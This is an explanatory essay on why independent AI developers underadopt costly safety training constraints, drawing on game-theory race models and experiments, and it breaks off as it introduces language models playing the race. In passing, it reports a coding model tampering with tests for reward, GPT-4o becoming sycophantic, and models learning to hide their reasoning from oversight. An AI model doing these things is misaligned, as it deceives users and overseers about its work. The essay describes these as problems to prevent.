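# Getting independent AI developers to adopt safety training practices that cost them

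## What a costly training constraint is, and why adoption is a group problem

A training constraint is a rule about how a developer trains an AI model, intended to make the model safer. It may govern which data the model learns from, which behaviour earns a reward during training, or what extra examples the developer adds before release. Many constraints are costly because they take computing time or staff, delay the launch, weaken the model, or lead customers to leave for a rival. A developer is anyone who trains or retrains a model, from a company with hundreds of millions of dollars to spend down to one person adapting a free model at home. No authority sets training rules for all of them, so each decides alone whether to adopt a constraint. Much of the benefit, a lower chance of serious accidents and misuse, goes to everyone, including developers who did not adopt it.

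### Where a constraint enters training

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a general-purpose model into stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of these examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, or parameters (the strengths of its internal connections), when the model makes mistakes. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet adapted to a particular use.

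Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical images or model answers to customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring system rewards or penalises them, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more frequent. The scores may reflect human raters' preferences or an automatic check of whether a sum is right or a program runs. Developers also train many recent models to write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer.

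Developers can apply a constraint at any of these points, the earliest being the data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dual-use biology, which has both medical and weapons uses, from a pretraining set. A keyword list cleared about 92% of the documents, leaving the rest to a small classifier, so filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The team then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter. The filtered models lacked the targeted knowledge, resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on it, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They could still use such information when a prompt supplied it. The models were small, and the team did not train them to compete with the best of their size, so it remains unclear what a leading company would lose by filtering.

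In safety fine-tuning, which comes after pretraining, the developer trains the model on examples of declining a dangerous request or answering it harmlessly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a related technique, in which the developer adds synthetic text to the pretraining data to improve the model's later behavior.

A developer can also change the reward. If a coding model earns points only for passing tests, it can earn the same points by tampering with the tests, so the developer may subtract points for tampering. A reward is called shaped when it encourages or discourages chosen behaviours in addition to rewarding success at the task.

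A developer can also constrain training by leaving a signal out of the reward. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. According to OpenAI, several changes that had each looked beneficial may together have made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with whatever they said. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down. A rule against rewarding users' votes would have been a training constraint, but it might also have made the model less popular. Users in trials had rated the new version well, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI decided to launch it because of those ratings. A developer may keep the chain of thought out of the reward for a related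 reason, which is that a model rewarded for reasoning that reads well may learn to write reasoning that hides what it is doing.

### Training rules and other safety promises

Most public promises about AI safety concern something other than constraints on training. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. The usual risk management tools include tests for dangerous abilities and incident reports. Other promises concern disclosure, the security of model weights, or the pace of development. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for instance, commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building human-level general AI first.

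A lab (a large developer that builds its own models from scratch) could keep every one of these promises and train its model exactly as it would have anyway. A bad test result may send the model back for more training, but training is harder for outsiders to see than testing. Anyone can notice that a promised test report has not appeared, while the reward formula stays inside the company. The public knows little about how labs develop the most advanced models, partly because companies protect trade secrets. Customers therefore have trouble paying extra for a training constraint, and rivals have trouble checking that it exists. A good record on testing or disclosure is only indirect evidence about training.

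### Who would adopt, and what they would pay

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance, money or time a developer loses by making a model safer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the term to a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and others. Papers that measure lost accuracy on standard tests often call it the "safety tax". Definitions vary. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term for the computing and time that slow development down, while *Alignment Pretraining* counts lost general ability and the difficulty of implementation. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) defines the tax more strictly, as the capability lost in bringing a model to a fixed level of safety, and treats the data or computing used to get there as a separate quantity. The distinction is useful because a method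 can preserve most of a model's capability but require a lot of data or computing, or the reverse.

Closed labs, which keep their weights private and sell access, can constrain every stage of training. They can also put filters and monitors around the finished model, which can partly substitute for a training constraint. For these labs, the delay a constraint causes may matter more than the computing it requires. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that developers lose the most by being careful when being first to market is worth a lot, since a leader can lock in users and scarce talent. They add that latecomers often do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

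Refused requests are a more visible cost. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people see answers from two models and pick the better one. Answers that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, compared with 16% for refusals on technical grounds and 36% for ordinary answers. Users were more forgiving when the request was plainly sensitive, for example when it involved illegal content. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, a study of 480 people by Zheng, Hu and colleagues, answers that gave general information without usable detail cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. So part of the cost depends on how well the developer trains the model to refuse, and losing votes on a comparison site doesn't necessarily mean losing subscribers.

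Open-weight labs publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and retrain the models, and the labs cannot recall them. O'Brien and colleagues note that retraining can consistently undo existing safety fine-tuning within several hundred steps, so an open-weight lab may take on the burden of a constraint that its users then remove. Being less strict can also bring in users. Using data from the same comparison site, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) estimated in *User preferences for large language model refusals* that closed models give better answers but refuse more, which lets weaker open models compete for risky requests. In their model, a uniform refusal policy could shift the market towards the closed labs. A closed lab that loses users by being strict alone might therefore gain from a rule that binds all its competitors, and open-weight developers would have a commercial reason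 to resist such a rule.

Downstream developers retrain or adapt a model that somebody else released. They cannot filter the original pretraining data, and their budgets are much smaller than the original developer's. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. For downstream developers, a safety constraint mostly takes up staff time and lowers accuracy at the one job they care about. They may also weaken a safeguard by accident, since fine-tuning a reasoning model on further chains of thought can make it much less safe.

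### Five developers and one constraint

Suppose five developers can each adopt a constraint that costs the adopter 3 and gives each of the five, including the adopter, a benefit of 1. The benefit might be a lower risk of an accident that would discredit the whole industry. If all five adopt, each ends up with 5 − 3 = 2, compared with 0 if none do. A developer that adopts alone gets 1 − 3 = −2, and one that holds out while the other four adopt gets 4. Whatever the others do, a developer is 2 worse off if it adopts than if it holds out. If each considers only its own result, all five will hold out and get 0, even though each would get 2 if they all adopted.

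This is a collective-action problem, in which all would gain if all acted but each has reason not to. The holdout with 4 is free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, explain underinvestment in AI safety the same way, since the costs fall on the company that acts and the benefits reach everyone. The problem arises whenever adopting costs more than the adopter's own share of the benefit but less than the benefit to the whole group, here between 1 and 5. Partial cooperation can still be worthwhile, because three adopters break even and four gain 1 each. Four developers who could make a binding agreement to adopt would therefore do better than if nobody adopted, even though the fifth would still get 4.

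If customers reward each adopter with an extra 2.5 and give holdouts nothing, a developer that adopts alone gets 1 + 2.5 − 3 = 0.5, compared with 0 for not adopting. Adopting is better by 0.5 whatever the others do. Any reward above 2 would be enough, and a fine of 2.5 on each holdout would work equally well.

We can instead return to the original figures and change the benefit so that each developer receives 5, but only if all five adopt. The benefit would take this form if the constraint guarded against a disaster that any one careless developer could cause. If everyone adopts, each again ends with 2, and a developer that dropped out would save 3 but lose 5, so nobody wants to leave. If nobody adopts, a lone adopter would give up 3 and gain nothing, so nobody wants to start. Both outcomes are therefore stable. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each party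 prefers to cooperate if it expects the others to.

| What each developer gets | Original figures | Customers add 2.5 | Benefit of 5 only if all adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five adopt | 2 | 4.5 | 2 |
| None adopts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lone adopter | −2 | 0.5 | −3 |
| Lone holdout | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Trusting the other developers doesn't help with the original figures, because a developer who is certain that the other four will adopt still gets 4 by not adopting and only 2 by adopting. Trust can help in the assurance game, where adopting yields 5p − 3 on average if p is the probability that all four others adopt. That is better than the 0 from not adopting when p exceeds 0.6. If the four decide independently, each must be about 88% likely to adopt. With twenty developers and the same payoffs, each of the others must be about 97% likely, so a constraint that works only if everybody follows it is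 fragile when there are many developers. Askell and colleagues conclude that a stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma (the two-player version of the original case), because any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, and some changes solve only the stag hunt.

### Whether there is a problem to solve

Which of these situations real developers face is an empirical question that Askell and colleagues left open in 2019. Their analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, an assumption that formal models of AI races examine more closely. The answer may also depend on the constraint, and could differ between filtering that adds under 1% to the computing bill and giving up a reward signal that makes users happier.

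There is a reasonable argument that developers don't need to cooperate to adopt safety training. Customers who prefer safe products will pay more for them, and an unsafe release can damage a developer's reputation and lead to lawsuits and regulation. Some safety training also improves the product. When an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, users complained and OpenAI withdrew it. Surveys disagree about whether to assume that safety training reduces general performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the "safety tax" as an inevitable loss of general performance, whereas *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming a loss. The second approach is sounder because only experiments can show whether there is a loss and how large it is.

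Still, customers reward only the safety they can recognise and care about. The sycophantic model did well in trials before it drew complaints. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement in early 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a revolt among users who found its successor cold. By OpenAI's figure, they were only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, so the protest is weak evidence of a commercial cost. The market argument is weakest for rare disasters and for injuries to people who never bought the product, since neither shows up in a customer's daily experience.

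In *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA* (2021), Buck Shlegeris, then chief technology officer of the research organisation Redwood Research, suggested a simple rule for predicting adoption. Under this rule, labs will build aligned models (models that behave as their developers intend) if the pressure to use reliable techniques exceeds the inconvenience of using them. Pressure comes from a lab's leaders, employees, investors, regulators and customers. Inconvenience can be large even when the finished model is just as good, because the technique may need unfamiliar software, more moving parts, or work with human labellers, which machine-learning researchers dislike. Shlegeris's rough personal guess, not based on any model, was that perhaps 30% of the risk from AI accidents lay in cases where researchers had more or less found a solution in time but the relevant labs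 did not use it.

The rule applies to one lab at a time and accounts for rivals mainly through its exception, which is that even strong pressure may fail if a technique makes the product uncompetitive. Redwood tried to reduce the inconvenience by testing techniques at small scale, so that labs could adopt them with fewer surprises. In the five-developer example, that means lowering the cost of 3. Once the cost falls below 1, each developer gains by adopting alone, whatever it expects the other four to do.

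## What game-theory models say about when developers adopt

The five-developer example started from given payoffs. Game theorists derive payoffs from assumptions about how developers compete, then look for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no developer could do better by changing only its own choice. Their results are deduced from those assumptions, and most concern how fast developers work or how careful they are in general, so applying them to a rule about training requires interpretation.

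### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is c − s, so safety slows progress, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. Winning safely is worth 1, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A training constraint fits this model fairly well, since it is a precaution that slows a developer's progress.

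Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival gains it s × e. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has raised the risk of disaster by ε. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With e = 1 and µ = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. The risk rises with the number of teams because each team is less likely to win and so gives less weight to the danger it adds. Lower enmity reduces the risk. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, both choose complete safety.

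Knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous. If all capabilities are public, the leader takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the runner-up. Its safety equals the capability gap between them divided by e, so a closer race is riskier. With e = 1 and µ = 1 again, the risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. More teams generally raise the risk, but they can lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team seldom beats a large field.

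In the model, halving what a team gives up for full safety has the same effect as doubling µ. When nobody knows anything, this would cut the risk from 50% to zero with two teams, but only from 80% to 60% with five. Techniques that require less sacrifice, the route Redwood Research took, therefore help in a race too, but they help less when there are many teams.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once and cannot make a promise, watch whether others keep theirs, or respond if they don't.

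### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues used a more general game to identify what makes cooperation more likely. A developer gets *a* if both developers cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it alone holds out, and *d* if neither cooperates. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is larger than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Cooperation is therefore more likely when developers trust each other more (higher *p*), gain more if both cooperate (higher *a*), lose less by cooperating alone (higher *b*), gain less by holding out alone (lower *c*), and lose more if neither cooperates (lower *d*).

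It is hard for developers to trust each other to follow a training constraint. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language companion to the paper, suggests that companies build trust by disclosing what they invest in safety and publicly committing to a high standard, but neither step would let a rival inspect a reward formula.

A developer that adopts a safety practice runs little risk of losing out to competitors that don't if the practice is cheap data filtering, and more if it means giving up a reward that pleases users. Law can reduce that risk. Manufacturers had to switch to lead-free solder to sell electronics in the European Union, so companies that complied faced little competition there from those that didn't. A law that allowed only models trained under a given constraint onto the market would protect adopters in the same way, provided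 inspectors could check the training.

A company gains little by ignoring a standard that makes products work together. A USB connector with a different shape, for example, wouldn't fit most devices. Ignoring a constraint on training carries no such penalty, because the model still runs on the same chips and serves the same customers. The advantage of holding out therefore shrinks only if complying becomes less burdensome or somebody punishes developers who don't comply.

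The remaining factors, shared upside and shared downside, depend on developers seeing that their gains and losses are linked. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the US nuclear industry created and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private body to evaluate its plants. An AI accident might have a similar effect on training, but only if investigators traced it to how the developer had trained the model.

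Askell and colleagues add that repeated dealings make cooperation easier, since a company that cheats today can expect retaliation later. Very rapid progress would weaken this incentive by leaving less time to retaliate. Close competition also discourages cooperation, because it raises the gain from cheating and so makes each company trust the others less. They acknowledge that real companies cooperate to varying degrees, and that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement. They give the direction of each of their five factors' effects, but not the size.

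### Pledges with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race with promises and punishment. Two developers each choose between safe and unsafe work every round until one or both reach a large prize. Safe work costs money and moves a developer forward at speed 1. Unsafe work avoids that cost and is faster, at speed s, but it carries a setback risk, which is the probability that an unsafe developer loses everything it has gained.

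Developers as a group do better with unsafe work when the setback risk is below 1 − 1/s, where s is the speed of unsafe work relative to safe work, because the extra speed outweighs the risk of ruin. But a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to work safely or unsafely will prefer safe work only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). This threshold is higher because an unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half. At s = 1.5, the thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Between them, both developers would do better if both worked safely, but they tend to work unsafely.

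In the simulations, 100 developers copied whichever strategies did well. Before a race between two developers, each could offer a conditional commitment, a pledge to work safely that took effect only if the other signed too. If a signatory worked unsafely, either the other developer or an outside institution slowed it down as punishment. A developer that imposed this penalty also lost some of its own speed. Developers that refused to sign could work unsafely without penalty.

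Han and colleagues compared these pledges with blanket punishment of all unsafe work. When punishing slowed the punisher only a little and the punished developer a lot, the blanket rule suppressed unsafe work even at low setback risks, where developers as a group would have gained from it. Under the pledge system, developers at those risks declined to sign. Pledges also did better in the lower part of the dilemma range, such as at a setback risk of 60%, particularly when punishing a rival slowed the punisher as much as the rival. Developers that signed and punished cheats also worked unsafely against anyone who refused to sign, so refusing gave no lead. At risks of 75% and 90%, safe work prevailed under both systems. Pledges are therefore most useful when a regulator can't tell how risky a technology is or has only weak penalties.

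However, Han and colleagues make two assumptions that favour the pledges. First, they assume that a setback hurts only the unsafe developer, as in the earlier model they built on, *To regulate or not* (2019), and so they leave out harm to the public. Including it would lower the 33% threshold, and some of what they call over-regulation would then look like ordinary protection. Second, they assume that the partner or institution sees every breach. Even so, some developers in the simulations signed and cheated when punishment was inefficient. Cheating would be easier still with a pledge about training, since a developer could sign it and go on training as before.

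### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In September 2026, after several heads of AI companies had called for slower development, Fudenberg and Koh examined in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, two firms each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate g, also between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike, and its probability per unit of time (the hazard rate) stays level or rises as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

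Until then, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns exp(αA − βB) at each moment. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. Firms discount future profits at rate r. A racing firm always develops at speed 1. Once two pacing firms are level with each other and with the threshold, they develop at speed g, which keeps them out of danger. If one of them is ahead, the other races to catch up while the leader waits, provided the wait isn't too costly.

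The outcome depends on the effective hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's term for the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the true hazard, which may change. The table gives their cutoffs for strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions, along with the values when α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | With these figures | Equilibria |
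|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.1 | Only racing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.1 to 0.25 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.25 | Only pacing |

To see where these cutoffs come from, suppose the discount rate r is 0.3 and the hazard above the threshold is a constant h. If both firms pace, each firm's profit grows at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 with no risk, so pacing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5. If both race, each firm's profit grows at 0.2, but the hazard is added to the discount rate, so racing is worth 1/(0.3 + h − 0.2) = 1/(0.1 + h). Pacing is better for both firms once h exceeds 0.1.

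That doesn't by itself make pacing an equilibrium, because neither firm can choose what both will do. Suppose h = 0.15 and each firm must pick one speed permanently. If one races while the other paces, the racing firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35, and its payoff is 1/(0.45 − 0.35) = 10. The pacing firm's profit shrinks at a rate of 0.05 and it still faces the danger its rival creates, so its payoff is 1/(0.45 + 0.05) = 2.

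| One firm's payoff at h = 0.15 | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 5 | 2 |
| Firm races | 10 | 4 |

Racing is better whatever the rival does, even though both firms would prefer 5 to 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma again.

Pacing becomes an equilibrium when firms can respond to each other. Suppose both firms pace until one of them races, and then both race forever. If each firm sees the other's capabilities immediately, a firm that speeds up faces a racing rival at once and gets 4 instead of 10, so it does better to keep pacing and get 5. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, for hazards up to the upper cutoff, firms can sustain permanent pacing exactly when it is worth at least as much to each of them as racing. In this example, that is true from h = 0.1 upwards.

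Always racing also remains an equilibrium until h reaches 0.25, because a firm that expects its rival to race regardless does best to race too. Between 0.1 and 0.25, the firms therefore face something like an assurance game, in which the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Above 0.25, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm with a small lead would rather slow down for a while, even against a rival that never does. The firm values the safe interval more than the lead it gives up.

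Whether firms pause also depends on how long safety would take to catch up. If h = 0.15 and the firms are tied but already above the threshold, they do better to keep racing when the wait is longer than about one unit of time. Faster safety research makes restraint easier, and raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 would lower the cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.04 and from 0.25 to 0.1.

Cooperation between firms can put everyone else at risk. When h is between 0.1 and 0.2 in this example, Fudenberg and Koh's results allow an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. The firms in the model care only about profit, and would pace under a wider range of conditions if they also counted the losses to society.

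### When rivals cannot see

Companies often have internal models that are more capable than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh model this with a lag L before a new capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. It keeps that lead because both firms then race at the same top speed.

With the figures above and h = 0.15, secretly racing is worth 10 − 6e^(−0.1L). That is 4 with no lag, as before, but it rises towards 10 as the lag grows. It passes 5, the value of pacing, when L is about 1.8, so pacing can't last if the lag is longer than that. At h = 0.2 the limit on the lag is about 4.6, and from h = 0.25 pacing can last with any lag. The time unit is arbitrary, but with r = 0.3, profit one unit away is worth about a quarter less than profit today.

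A training constraint is likely to be harder still to sustain, because a release reveals roughly what a model can do but not which behaviours earned rewards in training. For a hidden training method, the lag may never end. In the example, an endless lag makes secret racing worth 10 at h = 0.15, and pacing lasts only if h is at least 0.25, the level at which a firm would keep pacing alongside a pacing rival even if it were sure the rival would never find out about a breach. If the analogy between hidden capability and hidden method holds, a training constraint that nobody outside can observe should last only where a developer certain to escape detection would gain nothing by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh do not prove that step.

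The analogy is weaker for constraints whose effects can be detected in the finished model. Testers could look for the dangerous knowledge that a data filter should have kept out, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their own models. A rule about rewards is harder to check this way, because different rewards can produce similar behaviour on any given test. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the company, such as the testing organisation METR, could reveal internal progress before release. The evaluator would also need access to the training data and the reward to verify a training constraint.

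Armstrong and colleagues' result that information makes races more dangerous seems to conflict with the case for openness because their teams choose only once. Learning that a rival is close can therefore only tempt those teams to take more risk, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use what they see to deter cheating. Inspectors might deter cheating without tempting rivals to take more risk if they confirmed that a developer was following a training rule but did not disclose how capable its models were.

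Faster detection can still backfire, as *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) shows in a related model. In the model, a firm can stop developing but never restart, and each firm worries that its rival may be a type that never stops. In the paper's numerical illustration, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If firms take three time units on average to learn that a rival has stopped, they can still agree to stop together. If they take one unit, they can't, because each would rather keep going and wait for proof that the other has stopped. If they take half a unit, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will follow quickly. Such low trust can be enough only because the illustration assumes a very high hazard. More generally, a modest improvement in monitoring may encourage developers to wait for others to go first, and this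 probably applies to training too.

Agreements to show restraint may not always need verification. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft paper on dangerous technologies, models a technology leader that shares some of its advances in return for restraint. Under some conditions, the arrangement holds even when nobody can confirm compliance. Whether it holds depends largely on the size of the leader's advantage, which sometimes must be neither too small nor too large.

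### How far the results hold up

Several of these models have only two players, but *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) allows any number of firms, which divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a critical number, they race even though winning has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win.

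This supports the conclusion that more competitors usually make restraint harder, although Armstrong and colleagues' exception still applies. Fudenberg and Koh's exact cutoffs are for two firms and may not carry over to larger groups. Their July model does show that, even with more firms, competition can't push the technology beyond a fixed limit if every firm immediately sees who has stopped. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors' model also gives some encouragement to a firm acting alone, because rivals should slow down when one firm convincingly commits to a slower, safer course. However, rivals have little reason to believe that commitment if the firm's training method is secret.

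Most of the models also assume that disaster strikes everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues give every firm a payoff of 0 in a disaster, and so assume that it affects all of them equally. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, a greater shared danger produces more restraint. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by contrast, players race however large the catastrophe would be if the winner gains a sizeable advantage. The effect of shared danger depends on whether a developer lowers it by holding back. If a rival will take the same risk anyway, both face the catastrophe either way, so it gives neither a reason to stop.

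*Racing to Ruin* also considers the case where the danger persists after development stops. Firms then respond to how fast the risk is growing, not to how high it is. A severe but constant risk doesn't restrain them, because stopping wouldn't reduce it and they have less future profit to protect. So fear of disaster won't always make developers careful. It is safer to conclude that a developer will adopt a constraint sooner when it would bear the harm itself, through lawsuits or lost customers, or when its own choice makes a real difference to the shared risk.

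In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose how fast to develop, whereas a training constraint governs how they train. A developer could, for example, filter its data and move almost as fast as before. A good constraint might lower the hazard at a given level of capability or help the safety threshold rise faster, but the model treats both as beyond the firms' control. Its cutoffs therefore can't predict whether developers will adopt a particular constraint. Models in which developers choose safety directly, such as Armstrong and colleagues', are a better guide, and they suggest that adoption depends heavily on how burdensome the constraint is. The argument about observability also applies to any constraint burdensome enough to be worth evading.

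None of the models includes open-weight developers or people who retrain released models. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, the danger depends only on the more capable firm, so a developer that is well behind adds no danger until it catches up. That assumption may be reasonable for dangers that only the most advanced models pose, but it fails for misuse of weaker models, because someone can download one and remove its safeguards regardless of what the leading labs have agreed.

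Threats are also less useful against such developers. A lab can deter another lab from racing by threatening to race in response, but a person adapting a free model at home has no lead to lose. The rival in *Racing to Ruin* that never stops roughly represents such a developer, and firms in that model stop holding back when they think such a rival is too likely. An open-weight release may also weaken the bargain in *IAEA Solution*, because a leader that has already given its technology to everyone has less to offer in return for restraint.

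## How people and language models behave in experimental AI races

Game-theory models assume that developers choose whatever benefits them most. Experiments can test whether people do this when money is at stake. In two papers from 2026, people and language models play a simplified AI race. Other experiments, on shared costs and benefits, include features the race leaves out, such as talking, pledges and fines. None of the players trains a model, and a move labelled "Safe" resembles a training constraint only in that it slows the player down and lowers a risk.

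### Two people in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked pairs of paid online participants to play rival technology companies. In each round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The choices also earned points immediately.

| Points per round | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
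|---|---|---|
| Player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. The winner, or each tied player, could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race, but a loser faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, multiplied by the share of that player's moves that were Unsafe.

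Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe each earn 9 points and half of the 100-point prize, for a total of 59 each. A player who always chooses Unsafe against a Safe rival earns 21.6 points and the whole prize, but keeps the total of 121.6 only if there is no setback.

| Average total over nine rounds | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe against always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
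| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Unsafe against always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Safe against always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At 10%, there isn't much of a dilemma, since two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the four totals form an assurance game, since each player earns more by matching the rival's choice.

Players can also mix their moves, which restores the incentive to play Unsafe. If the rival doesn't respond, a single Unsafe move substantially raises a player's average total at every risk level. Someone who plays Unsafe once and Safe eight times against an always-Safe rival wins by half a step. Even in the 90% version, the setback risk is then only 10%, and the average total is about 99 points instead of 59.

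Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses. The results supported neither. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, people chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but they found no significant link.

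The researchers added the 10% version after seeing these results, and participants in that version chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That rate was significantly higher than in the other two versions in a simple comparison. But the 10% version ran months later with a different mix of people (69% were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version), and the difference was no longer significant in regressions that accounted for nationality and other traits. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a higher private risk makes people more careful.

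### Responding to a rival

The paper's main findings come from analyses the researchers chose after their planned ones failed. These analyses cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from the second round on. In the fullest regression, a rival's Unsafe move in the previous round multiplied a player's odds of playing Unsafe by about 1.8 (a coefficient of about 0.61), which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

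This effect was statistically significant in every version of the main regression that included it. It was weaker in the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, which lets the general level of Unsafe play differ between pairs. The coefficient there was 0.28, enough to raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to 57%, and it narrowly missed significance. Part of the larger estimate may therefore come from pairs in which both people were inclined to play Unsafe anyway.

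The evidence on the effect of falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is less robust. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of Unsafe play by about a third. This effect was barely significant when the regression included the player's first move, and not significant otherwise. After a round in which the player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, being further behind slightly lowered the estimated odds of Unsafe play. People who opened with Unsafe also tended to play it more later, but this link was also only marginally significant in the fullest regression.

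The experiment gives moderate support to the idea that one player's carelessness leads others to be careless, and less support to the idea that players who are behind take more risks. Both findings are associations. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that each move depends on the whole history of the race, so the regressions don't isolate the effect of any single move.

The setback in this game falls only on a winner, so the experiment tests rivalry but not free riding on a shared benefit. A player's carelessness can't cause a setback for the other player or a bystander. In the 90% version, a player can even score more by losing on purpose. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, a player who opens with Safe and then plays Unsafe stays half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points, while matching the rival throughout earns an average of about 7. A real company that trained its models carelessly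 would still face the consequences if it came second.

The players also could not talk to each other, sign a contract or call in an auditor. But they saw each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk after every round, which is far more than one lab can see of another's training.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had language models play this game and extended it to up to five players. The researchers first checked whether the models could follow the race. A model can return a correctly formatted move without tracking who is ahead or what the move will earn, and one such mistake changes every later round.

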